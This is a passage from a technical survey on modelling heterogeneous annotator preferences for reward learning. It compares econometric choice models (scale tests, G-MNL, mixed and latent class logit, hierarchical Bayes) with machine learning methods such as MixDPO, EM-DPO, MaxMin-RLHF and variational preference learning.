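When annotators differ in taste as well as scale, scale affects whose tastes dominate. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a long answer by one unit and have scale 3, while 60% prefer a short one by one unit and have scale 1. The long answer wins 54.2% of comparisons. If everyone had scale 1, it would win 45.4%. The more consistent group's advantage shrinks as preferences get stronger, because both groups then choose almost without error. If the preferences were three units instead of one, the long answer would win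 only 42.8%, even with the unequal scales.

### Comparing two groups

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare the tastes and scales of two known groups in 1993. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) set out the steps in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* For an ordinary logit with $K$ coefficients, they are:

1. Fit each group separately and add the two log-likelihoods to get $L_1$.
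2. Fit one set of coefficients to both groups, multiplying all of the second group's feature differences by a relative scale $\mu$. Search for the $\mu$ that gives the highest log-likelihood, $L_2$.
3. Test for equal tastes by comparing $2(L_1 - L_2)$ with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If the statistic is too large, conclude that tastes differ and stop.
4. Otherwise, fit the joint model again with $\mu = 1$ to get $L_3$, and test for equal scales by comparing $2(L_2 - L_3)$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

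The procedure stops at step 3 if tastes differ, because no single multiplier relates the two groups' coefficients. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a survey in which tastes differed between South Africa and Zimbabwe (test statistic 44.47), so the researchers modelled the countries separately.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show in *Discrete choice models* how the test can mislead. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. The separate fits had a total log-likelihood of −10,929.05, and a joint fit with a relative scale of 0.32 did almost as well. The statistic for equal tastes was 0.02, below the 5% critical value of 7.81. Forcing equal scales lowered the log-likelihood to −10,941.14, giving a statistic of about 24 against a critical value of 3.84. An analyst following the procedure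 would conclude that the groups had the same tastes and that the second was about a third as consistent.

The second group placed no value on two of the four attributes, but its choices were so noisy that coefficients of zero fitted about as well as small ones. The test failed to reject equal tastes because it lacked the power to detect the difference between the groups.

Davis and colleagues found a more extreme case in a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They compared 68 people who appeared to have answered at random with the rest. With a relative scale of about 0.00000002, the test did not reject equal tastes. Any group that answers at random will also pass, because multiplying anyone's coefficients by almost zero makes their choices random. A developer should therefore also check how precisely each group's coefficients are estimated.

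The assumption of equal tastes is most convincing when the two groups are the same people under different conditions. Davis and colleagues compared how 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important reasons from a list. The test did not reject equal tastes, and the "least important" choices had a relative scale of 0.37. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a developer who collects rankings should estimate a separate scale for the lower ranks. The same approach could test whether fatigue makes annotators less consistent, by comparing their choices at the start and end of a shift.

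The chi-squared comparison needs some care with annotation data because it assumes a modest number of coefficients, and a simple logit treats one person's answers as independent of each other. For a large reward model, a developer could keep the network's features fixed and compare predictions for new annotators under three versions: shared coefficients, shared coefficients with a scale for each group, and separate coefficients for each group.

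### Can an analyst find scale without knowing the groups?

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) tried to estimate differences in scale between individuals without sorting people into groups first. Their paper, *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, appeared in a journal in 2010. The model (G-MNL) gives person $i$ the coefficients

$$\theta_i = \mu_i \bar\beta + \gamma\,\eta_i + (1-\gamma)\,\mu_i \eta_i,$$

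where $\bar\beta$ is the average taste, $\eta_i$ is the person's departure from it, and $\mu_i$ is a random scale with a lognormal distribution. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale also multiplies the departures. Removing $\eta_i$ leaves a model in which people differ only in scale, while fixing $\mu_i$ at 1 leaves the usual mixed logit with normally distributed tastes.

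Fiebig and colleagues fitted all three models to ten datasets of survey choices and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit but penalises each extra parameter. G-MNL was best in seven datasets and the scale-only model in three, so a model with random scale beat the usual mixed logit in all ten. G-MNL also better described people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people who chose nearly at random. Scale alone accounted for more of the improvement in fit for medical procedures and mobile phones than for pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. The researchers tentatively suggest that scale differs more between people when the options are complex. If so, differences in scale should matter in annotation, where people often compare long technical answers.

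Hess and Rose replied in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that a better fit doesn't show that the model has found differences in scale. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a more flexible distribution, which may fit better for other reasons. They tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish travellers between routes that differed in time and cost. The table shows each model's log-likelihood, where values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

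| Distribution of the time and cost coefficients | Without random scale | With random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal | −9,664 | −9,367 |
| Correlated normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Independent lognormal | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Correlated lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

In the first three rows, adding a random scale greatly improves the fit. In the last row the gain almost disappears, because the product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal and the random scale adds nothing new. The remaining difference of three points is simulation error. If $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are the sizes of the time and cost coefficients, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_C$ the tastes behind them, then with scale independent of tastes

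$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log\theta_T, \log\theta_C) = \mathrm{Var}(\log\mu) + \mathrm{Cov}(\log\beta_T, \log\beta_C).$$

The choices determine only the left-hand side, so the analyst can attribute a positive covariance entirely to scale, or entirely to people who dislike long journeys also disliking high fares, and the fit will be the same.

Assuming that people differ only in scale can also distort estimates of their tastes. In the Danish data, an ordinary logit gave a value of time of about 38 kroner an hour. The scale-only model fitted much better but gave a value under 9 kroner.

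Hess and Train explain the problem with an example about appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which creates a positive correlation between the coefficients on rebates and loans. But people who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which creates a negative one. Differences in scale add another positive correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 combines all three, so researchers can't tell from it how large each one is. The same would apply if annotators' coefficients on accuracy and detail rose together. Annotators with higher coefficients on both may be more consistent, or they may want thorough answers.

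A mixed logit that lets all its coefficients correlate already allows for scale differences. With ten coefficients it has 45 correlations, whereas the usual G-MNL represents them all with one parameter. BIC penalises the 44 extra parameters, which helps explain the BIC results. Fiebig and colleagues report that in their simulations BIC tended to favour versions without correlated tastes even when tastes were correlated. Their results are good evidence that independent normal tastes describe people poorly, but weak evidence that differences in scale are the reason.

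Hess and Rose are right about identification, though they don't deny that people differ in scale. Their criticism doesn't apply to comparisons between known groups, where the analyst can estimate relative scale by assuming equal tastes. Separate evidence about how carefully people answered can also help separate scale from taste. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to give careless annotators less weight, but not to one who only wants to predict choices, because predictions depend on the distribution of $\theta_i$ and not on how it divides into scale and taste.

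### Reliability scores for individual annotators

Machine learning researchers often assume that all annotators share one reward and differ only in reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each crowdworker a parameter between −1 and 1 that multiplies the reward gap. A value of 1 represents a perfect annotator, 0 a spammer who answers at random, and −1 an adversary who reverses the labels. The paper estimates these parameters together with the rewards and notes that the unit of reward is again arbitrary.

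Scores like these can turn a disagreement about taste into an accusation of bad faith. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators value two jokes at +1 and 30% at −4. Two very different interpretations fit their choices equally well:

| | Reward for the jokes | The 70% who like them | The 30% who dislike them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | +4 | 0.25, fairly unreliable | −1, adversaries |
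| Second interpretation | −4 | −0.25, mildly adversarial | 1, perfect annotators |

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which also gives each annotator a signed parameter, notes that earlier work recognised this sign ambiguity. A developer could resolve it by assuming that most annotators are honest, but that would select the first interpretation and count the minority's dislike of jokes as evidence for jokes. If both groups also valued accuracy, one parameter per person could not fit all their choices, and the model would treat part of the minority's taste as noise.

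Repeated questions can help here too, because the people who dislike jokes would nearly always repeat their choice, while a spammer would do so only half the time. A reliability score should therefore draw on how often annotators agree with themselves as well as with others.

A low scale is also different from occasional inattention. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* contrasts the scaled model with an older method called Crowd-BT, in which an annotator reports the label given by the shared model with probability $q$ and otherwise reverses it:

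$$P_{\text{flip}} = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad P_{\text{scale}} = \sigma(\mu\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the shared reward gap. If $q = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.8$, the two models agree closely on small gaps. At a gap of 4, the first predicts that the annotator picks the better response 89% of the time and the second 96%. On still easier pairs, the first rate levels off at 90% while the second approaches 100%. This is why pairs with an obvious winner work as attention checks.

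*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment as a scale between 0 and 1, and uses golden questions to encourage careful work. A developer who knows the right answers to these questions can measure reliability without treating agreement with the majority as correct. With reward gaps of 1, about twenty questions per annotator would distinguish a scale of 1 from a scale of 3 at two standard errors. But someone who makes factual mistakes may still know very well which tone they prefer, so the score may not carry over to matters of taste.

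Reliability can also vary by task. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotion, estimates a separate reliability coefficient for each annotator on each emotional dimension. A prior keeps the estimates away from the extremes when an annotator has made few comparisons. The paper describes the coefficients as task-dependent model estimates, not independent measures of accuracy, which is the right way to read all such scores.

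An analyst can use known payments to separate scale from taste by dividing by the coefficient on money, as in the earlier travel example. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does this for people comparing allocations that each give them a cost and a payment, and assumes that money has the same value to everyone.

### A random sensitivity for every comparison

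Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) bring random scale into direct preference optimization with *MixDPO*. For each comparison, let $\Delta_\theta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the other one, relative to the starting model. Ordinary DPO multiplies this by a fixed constant, the $\tau$ of the earlier formula. MixDPO averages over a random multiplier $b$, and minimises

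$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p}\,\sigma(b\,\Delta_\theta)\Big].$$

The distribution $p$ is either lognormal or Gamma. The inner average has an exact formula for the Gamma distribution, but the researchers approximate it with 16 random draws per update for the lognormal. Training adjusts the distribution along with the policy.

They tested the method on three datasets: PRISM, with over 1,500 annotators; Community Alignment, with 3,196 before they restricted it to English; and Anthropic HH, the less diverse comparison, with about 115. GPT-4-Turbo judged each trained model's answers to 425 test prompts against the starting model's. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

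| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

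The 11.2-point gain highlighted in the abstract is for the Gamma version on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B. The same version loses 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. In a second set of results for the same methods, given in an appendix, the highlighted gain is only 5.3 points, from 58.7 to 64.0. In that set, a fixed lognormal distribution scored 63.5, while one learned at the rate used in the main results scored 61.0. So at least part of the improvement may come from changing the shape of the loss rather than from learning how annotators differ. The researchers also ran ordinary DPO only with a standard multiplier of 0.1, and tuning it might have closed some of the gap.

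Imai and colleagues also report that both versions improved results on PRISM for groups defined by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. Their measure was the average difference in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses. A policy that moves further from its starting point can increase this average for every group without ranking more pairs correctly. The share of pairs ranked correctly in each group would be a better test.

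MixDPO draws a new multiplier $b$ for each comparison and doesn't use annotators' identities, so the distribution of multipliers can't describe persistent differences between people. When $b$ is positive, a person chooses the first response if $b\Delta + \varepsilon > 0$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\varepsilon$ is the usual logistic noise. Dividing by $b$ gives $\Delta + \varepsilon/b > 0$. The random multiplier therefore only changes the distribution of the noise, which changes the link function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. A population in which everyone's noise is distributed like $\varepsilon/b$ would produce data with the same distribution.

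A better link function can still be useful. In the earlier example with scales 1 and 3, a link that averaged the two logistic curves would recover the true gaps of 0.2, 1 and 2 from the pooled win rates, but only if everyone had the same tastes. The multiplier in MixDPO is always positive, so the model can't represent annotators who want opposite things. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. That makes the model an odd fit for PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in values.

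The data may not identify the link function either. If each response appears in only one pair, a sufficiently flexible reward can match the same win rates with any of these curves. Chains of comparisons, in which A is compared with B, B with C, and A with C, provide more information. If half the annotators have scale 1 and half have scale 3, and the reward falls by 1 from A to B and again from B to C, then A beats B 84.2% of the time and B beats C equally often. An ordinary logit fitted to those two rates predicts that A beats C 96.6% of the time, but the true rate is 93.9%.

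Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of the learned multiplier as a measure of diversity in a dataset. However, doubling every multiplier and halving every $\Delta_\theta$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the variance depends partly on how far training moves the policy. In the Gamma runs, Anthropic HH had both a lower mean multiplier and a lower variance than the other datasets. The spread relative to the mean would not depend on the multipliers' scale, though differences in taste could still affect it.

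The averaged loss also changes how much each comparison influences training. When the policy is neutral between two responses, the gradient with respect to $\Delta_\theta$ has magnitude 0.5 both for a fixed multiplier of 1 and for a Gamma-distributed multiplier with MixDPO's initial shape and a mean of 1. When $\Delta_\theta = -5$, so that the policy strongly favours the rejected response, the magnitude is 0.99 for the fixed multiplier and only 0.27 for the Gamma version. The smaller gradient protects the policy from mistaken labels, but it also reduces the influence of people who disagree with what the policy has already learned.

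To learn about people, a developer would have to keep the multiplier fixed across each annotator's comparisons, as panel methods do with tastes:

$$-\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p}\prod_t \sigma(b\,\Delta_{it}),$$

where $\Delta_{it}$ is the value of $\Delta_\theta$ for annotator $i$'s $t$-th comparison. With scales 1 and 3, an annotator who judges two pairs with gaps of 1 picks the better response both times 72.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% if the scale changes at random between comparisons. About 470 annotators would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Even then, calling the result a difference in consistency requires the assumption that everyone shares the same tastes.

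## Fitting the distribution of tastes across annotators

A multiplier that stays fixed across an annotator's comparisons can represent how consistent that person is, but not how their tastes differ from everyone else's. The mixed logit replaces the multiplier with a set of taste coefficients, $\beta$, and assumes that they follow some distribution $f(\beta \mid \theta)$ across people. The analyst estimates $\theta$, which might be the mean and covariance of a normal distribution.

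### Simulating the likelihood

Let $X_{it}$ be the features of the response that annotator $i$ chose in comparison $t$, minus the features of the response they rejected. For a sequence of $T_i$ binary choices, the panel formula given earlier becomes

$$L_i(\theta) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \sigma(\beta \cdot X_{it})\Big] f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta.$$

This integral has as many dimensions as there are taste coefficients, and usually no closed form, so analysts simulate it:

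1. For each annotator, draw $R$ sets of tastes from $f$ at the current value of $\theta$.
2. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of every choice the annotator made, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Average the $R$ products.
4. Take the log of the average and add up the logs over annotators.
5. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the total, and repeat.

We have to multiply before averaging because each annotator has the same tastes in all their choices. In the joke example, 70% of annotators value the answer with two jokes (A) at +1 and 30% value it at −4. Across all annotators, A is rejected in 48% of single choices. An analyst who averaged first would predict that 0.48², or 23%, of annotators reject it twice in a row. In fact, 34% do, because nearly everyone who dislikes jokes rejects A both times.

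McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, advise keeping the same random numbers each time $\theta$ changes, because new draws would make the likelihood jump around. They also note that the log of a simulated average is biased. The bias becomes negligible only if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of people. In their data on 4,654 people choosing between vehicles, the usual formula understated standard errors by 10–20% even with 250 draws. Long sequences of choices need even more draws, because most randomly drawn tastes predict twenty choices badly, so the few that predict them well dominate the average.

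### Sorting annotators into types

A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few types of people, so the integral becomes a sum. Nobody observes an annotator's type, but their choices give evidence about it. If the analyst already knew the two types in the joke example, Bayes' rule would give the probability that an annotator who rejects A once belongs to the minority:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.982}{0.3 \times 0.982 + 0.7 \times 0.269} = 0.61.$$

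After two rejections it is 0.85. After a single acceptance it is only 0.01, because people who dislike jokes almost never choose them.

In practice the analyst knows neither the types nor their shares. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both by alternating between them. Train (2008), in *EM Algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, sets out the steps for a logit with $C$ types:

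1. Guess each type's share $s_c$ and tastes $\beta_c$.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate $h_{ic}$, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $c$, from all of that annotator's choices.
3. Set each type's new share to the average of its $h_{ic}$ over annotators.
4. For each type, fit an ordinary logit to everyone's choices, giving annotator $i$'s choices the weight $h_{ic}$. The result is the type's new tastes.
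5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Standard software can run the weighted logits, and *Fitting nonparametric mixed logit models via expectation-maximization algorithm* (Pacifico, 2012) provides a routine for the statistics package Stata. Suppose each annotator in the joke example judges the pair three times, and the analyst starts with two types of equal share that value the jokes at +0.5 and −0.5. One pass moves the values to +0.90 and −0.79. After three passes they are +1.4 and −1.5, and the second type's share is 46%. That type's true value is −4 and its true share is 30%, so the estimates are still far off. EM often moves this slowly, so a small change between passes doesn't mean it has finished.

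It can also stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different set of types would fit better. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The starting types must also differ from one another. If they have the same tastes, every annotator gets the same weights and the types never separate. Train gets different starting values by splitting the sample into $C$ arbitrary parts and fitting a logit to each. *A Conditional Gradient Approach for Nonparametric Estimation of Mixing Distributions* instead treats the estimation as a convex problem over the whole distribution, so the overall problem has no local maxima that fall short of the best fit. Finding the best type to add at each step can still be hard.

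The number of types is harder to choose. Train fitted these models to 9,844 choices by 508 Californians between conventional and alternative-fuel vehicles. The table compares the models using BIC and AIC, a similar criterion that penalises extra parameters less. Lower values are better for both. The normal model's values are calculated from Train's log-likelihood and formulas.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
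|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 7 | −7,885 | 15,783 | 15,813 |
| Independent normal tastes | 14 | −6,318 | 12,664 | 12,723 |
| 8 types | 63 | −6,254 | 12,634 | 12,900 |
| 25 types | 199 | −5,991 | 12,379 | 13,221 |

Among the models with types, AIC selects 25 types and BIC selects 8, but the normal distribution has a better BIC than any of them. All of these models fit far better than the ordinary logit, so tastes clearly differ, and only the shape of their distribution is in doubt.

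A developer can rely much more on averages over all the types than on a description of any one type, even if the types are given names that make them sound like real groups. Fiebig and colleagues mention "couch potatoes" and "trend setters" as examples of such names from marketing. In Train's eight-type model, the first type's coefficient on purchase price was −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, while the average over all types was −3.7 with a standard error of 0.5. Part of the first type's uncertainty is artificial, since "type 1" in one resample of the data may be "type 2" in the next, but relabeling the types doesn't change the average.

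### How far to trust one annotator's choices

A developer who wants a personalised reward has to estimate one annotator's tastes, often from very few choices. Fitting a separate logit to those choices usually fails. If the annotator has rejected A twice, the best-fitting utility for A is minus infinity, because lowering it always makes two rejections more likely.

To fill in the missing information, the analyst can draw tastes from the fitted population, weight each draw by the probability it gives to the annotator's choices, and use the weighted average as the estimate. In the joke example, the estimate starts at the population average of −0.5, falls to −2.1 after one rejection and −3.3 after two, and can never go below −4.

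Hierarchical Bayes estimates each annotator's tastes and the population's mean and covariance together. It starts with a prior on the mean and covariance, then repeats two steps. It draws each annotator's tastes given their choices and the current mean and covariance, then draws a new mean and covariance given everyone's current tastes. The estimates are the averages of these draws over many cycles.

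These individual estimates are shrunk towards the population mean. Suppose the coefficient on length has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 across people, and an annotator's own choices suggest a coefficient of 2 with a standard error of 1, which takes about ten comparisons. With normal distributions, the weight on the annotator's own estimate is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2,$$

so the combined estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8. With four times as many choices the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 1.25.

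Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it distorts the estimates for unusual people most. Fiebig and colleagues quote a warning from marketing researchers that the thin tails of a normal distribution pull estimates for outlying individuals strongly towards the centre. An annotator with a rare and intense dislike may therefore look nearly average until they have made many choices. This particularly matters to a developer who wants to protect the worst-off users. A prior made of several normal distributions allows for distinct groups and shrinks the estimates for their members less.

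Individual estimates also vary less than the tastes they estimate, so a histogram of them understates how much people differ. In the joke example, with one choice per annotator, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 2.3 for the true utilities. Croissant (2020), in *mlogit*, similarly cautions that individual estimates are reliable only when each person has faced many choices.

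### What the approximation theorem permits

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions such as continuous utility and no ties. To prove this, they first approximate each person's true utility with a flexible function of the observed attributes that has random coefficients. They then add a Gumbel term, which makes the model a mixed logit but is so small that it rarely changes which option is best.

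The theorem requires the analyst to choose suitable functions of the attributes and a suitable distribution of tastes, but it provides no method for finding either. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can identify the result. Fiebig and colleagues complain that practitioners widely misread the theorem to mean that a logit with *normal* tastes can approximate any random utility model, "which is certainly not true".

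A mixed logit with normal tastes would repeat the pooled model's mistake in the joke example. A normal distribution is symmetric, so with a single pair its mean is positive whenever A wins more than half the time. Fitted to two answers per annotator, it matches both A's 51.7% share and the rate at which annotators change their answers, but its mean is about +0.1 when the true average is −0.5. The fitted mean approaches −0.5 when each annotator answers many times, because their utility is then estimated almost entirely from their own choices.

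*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed, finite set of options, a model with random coefficients can approximate every random utility model across all choices from the set if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. In practice this usually means that the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one. For example, a model of answers with zero, one and two jokes fails this condition if its only feature is the number of jokes. Giving each answer its own constant is not enough, because either no annotator will rank the one-joke answer first or none will rank it last. Adding the square of the number of jokes as a second feature solves this. In the paper's example of four DVDs with two features, the model could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings.

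A short list of named features limits which annotator preferences the model can represent, even if the distribution of tastes is perfectly flexible. Learned features are numerous enough to remove this limit for any one prompt, but they make the distribution much harder to estimate.

Analysts choose a distribution partly for what it implies about signs and extreme values. The lognormal keeps a coefficient positive but gives some people implausibly large values. Triangular distributions are bounded, but the common version uses one parameter for both the mean and the spread. The normal distribution allows coefficients of either sign. Croissant fitted it to 2,929 choices by Dutch travellers between pairs of train tickets. The estimated average value of an hour was 31% higher than with an ordinary logit, with a standard deviation 1.09 times the mean. This implies that 18% of travellers would pay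 for a longer journey, which is hard to believe. But it's entirely plausible that some people prefer longer responses and others prefer shorter ones.

A better-behaved distribution doesn't always fit better. In Train's vehicle data, lognormal and truncated normal tastes fitted considerably worse than normal ones. A grid of fixed points is quick to fit and assumes no shape for the distribution, but Train found the estimated means highly sensitive to the range the grid covered. For annotation data, it seems wise to compare a normal distribution with a mixture of two or three normals. If they imply different average utilities, the result depends on an assumption about the distribution that the data have not established.

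### Testing whether tastes vary

McFadden and Train provide a test that needs only an ordinary logit. For each feature $x$ that people might value differently, the analyst adds an artificial variable equal to half the squared distance between an option's $x$ and the average $x$ on offer, weighted by the fitted choice probabilities. If the artificial variables improve the fit significantly, tastes probably vary. For two responses, the difference between their artificial variables simplifies to

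$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_A - x_B)^2(1 - 2p_A),$$

where $p_A$ is the fitted probability of choosing A. This is zero for a pair that the model rates as even, so those pairs contribute nothing to the test. Opposite tastes, which leave every pair even, escape it altogether.

The test is weak even with three options. In one simulation of 1,000 choices, half the people had a coefficient of −0.5 and the other half 1.5, and the test detected the difference only 8% of the time at the 5% level. When half the people cared only about one feature and half only about another, it detected the difference 40% of the time. A developer therefore can't conclude from an insignificant result that annotators agree.

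Linked choices allow a much stronger test, which compares the fit of the mixed logit with that of the ordinary logit. For the Dutch travellers, adding correlated random tastes for time, changes and comfort gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 388 for six extra parameters, against a 5% critical value of about 13. The evidence that the tastes were correlated was less clear. Three standard tests all rejected independence, with statistics of 103, 43 and 10.5 against a critical value of 7.8, but differences in scale could also produce such correlations.

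### Reward models for different people

Machine learning researchers have reinvented most of these methods, usually with a neural network in place of a short list of coefficients. EM-DPO, the method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested with two and three responses, is a latent class model with a policy for each type. It uses all of an annotator's choices to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type, then trains each type's policy on the data weighted by those probabilities. In the experiments described earlier, it missed much of the difference between groups with opposite tastes.

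*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also used EM to fit a mixture of reward models, then trained one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This helped in experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B when preferences were diverse. But the arbitrary zero of each group's reward still affects which group counts as worst off. EM-DPO's companion method, MinMax-DPO, avoids this problem. It minimises the largest regret of any group (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Regret is the gap between a group's reward and the best that group could have had, so the arbitrary zeros cancel, though differences in units remain.

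These methods also require a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less computationally demanding alternative, reports that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives makes it unstable to train.

Some mixture methods assign a type to each comparison instead of each person. *MiCRo* (2025) models every judgement as coming from one of several subpopulations, whose shares depend on the prompt, and *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) likewise infers a type from one prompt and its two responses. Both make the mistake of averaging over types before multiplying across an annotator's comparisons. Even after an annotator had rejected jokes twenty times, the probability that they belonged to the minority would still be only 0.61 on each occasion. Such models can't represent an annotator's lasting tastes, though they can learn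 that different prompts call for different answers, which may well be useful.

Mixtures of neural networks can also collapse, so that the model uses only one component. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in robot tasks with a penalty that balances the load between components. The penalty is reasonable when the components only serve to fit complicated data. If they represented groups of people, a strong penalty could make a 10% minority look much larger than it is, which would distort the average.

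*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) is closer to hierarchical Bayes. An encoder network takes a set of comparisons by the same annotator and outputs a distribution over a short hidden vector $z$. The reward model then scores responses given $z$. Training also penalises distributions that are far from a common prior, which has the same effect as shrinkage. The trained encoder can estimate a new annotator's $z$ without further fitting. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has the same goal and uses a model that takes a new person's choices as examples and infers their reward from them.

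Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give all annotators a shared representation $\psi$ and each annotator a personal weight vector:

$$r_i(x, y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(\phi(x, y)),$$

where $\psi$ compresses the language model's many features into a few. They prove that pooling everyone's data to learn $\psi$ reduces the data needed, provided that people's weights are varied enough to cover every dimension. For annotators with too few choices of their own, they suggest fitting one weight vector per cluster of similar people. Their model has no population distribution, so nothing shrinks the personal weights except a limit on their size.

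Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a similar structure for a table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each item. They assume that a few hidden features explain most of the table, so they need far fewer comparisons from each user than if they estimated each user's ranking separately. The method also gives confidence intervals for individual scores. They tested it on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. It suits a fixed list of videos better than a policy that keeps writing new responses, because a new response has no column in the table.

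| Econometric method | Counterpart in reward learning | What it learns about each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Latent classes fitted by EM | EM-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF | probability of each type |
| Hierarchical Bayes | variational preference learning | a distribution over a short hidden vector |
| Random coefficients on a few factors | shared representation, low-rank scores | a short weight vector |
| A separate logit for each person | a separate reward model for each user | a full set of parameters |

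### Thousands of features and twenty choices

Researchers have few datasets for comparing these methods. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset that combines persistent user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. PRISM has 1,500 participants and 27,151 interactions. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of 19.5 comparisons per user, and as few as about 10 for some.

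Fitting a separate model to each user hardly works when each user provides little data. As a baseline, *EXACT* trained a small reward adapter for each of 10 PRISM users, who had about 20 pairs each. With three different base models, the adapters predicted 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% of preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had at most about 200 pairs, so the standard error from sampling alone is at least about 3.5 percentage points. Even the best of the three results is weak evidence that the adapters learned anything specific to each user.

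Other studies make the task easier by using more choices from each user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to unseen users. It also uses Reddit TLDR, a dataset of summaries, with 100 or 150 training pairs for each familiar user and 50 for each new one. A method that works with 50 pairs may not work with the ten or twenty that PRISM offers. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a language model write an evaluation before scoring a response for a particular user, and acknowledges that this is slower than outputting a score directly.

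Data preparation can also make the results look better than they are. *P-GenRM* turns PRISM's ratings into every possible pair and drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. *PEARL* keeps only interactions with four responses and a wide enough spread of ratings, which leaves 18.5% of them. Near-ties are hard to predict, but they are evidence about which differences a person doesn't care about, and removing them makes annotators look more decided. Using every pair also counts the same information more than once. Four rated responses give six pairs, whereas Train's vehicle study treated a ranking as a series of successive choices, of which a ranking of four contains only three.

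The usual mixed logit with correlated tastes has too many parameters to estimate, even with a much larger dataset. For a reward model with 2,880 learned features, the covariance matrix has 2,880 × 2,881 / 2, or about 4.1 million, distinct entries. The language models listed by Liu and colleagues have between 768 and 12,288 features, and so between 0.3 million and 75 million entries. Twenty choices per annotator are far too few to estimate that many.

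Learned features also have no fixed meaning. A developer could apply any reversible linear mixing to them, adjust the coefficients to match, and get the same rewards. An assumption that tastes for different features are independent could be true before the mixing and false after it. No one can say in advance which sign a coefficient should have, either. If training changes the features after the distribution of tastes is fitted, the distribution no longer applies, so the developer should freeze the features before fitting it.

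Low-rank factors solve the problem of size. Write annotator $i$'s tastes as

$$\beta_i = b + \Lambda z_i,$$

where $b$ is the average taste, $z_i$ is a short vector for each annotator, and $\Lambda$ translates it into coefficients on all the features. McFadden and Train used the same form and cite simulations in which a few factors captured quite complex differences. Five factors and 2,880 features need 14,400 entries in $\Lambda$, and each annotator has only five numbers to estimate. That is still a lot for PRISM's roughly 29,000 comparisons, so $\Lambda$ needs a penalty too. The individual factors have no more fixed meaning than the features, since rotating them leaves the rewards unchanged, and a developer should not label one "length" without checking.

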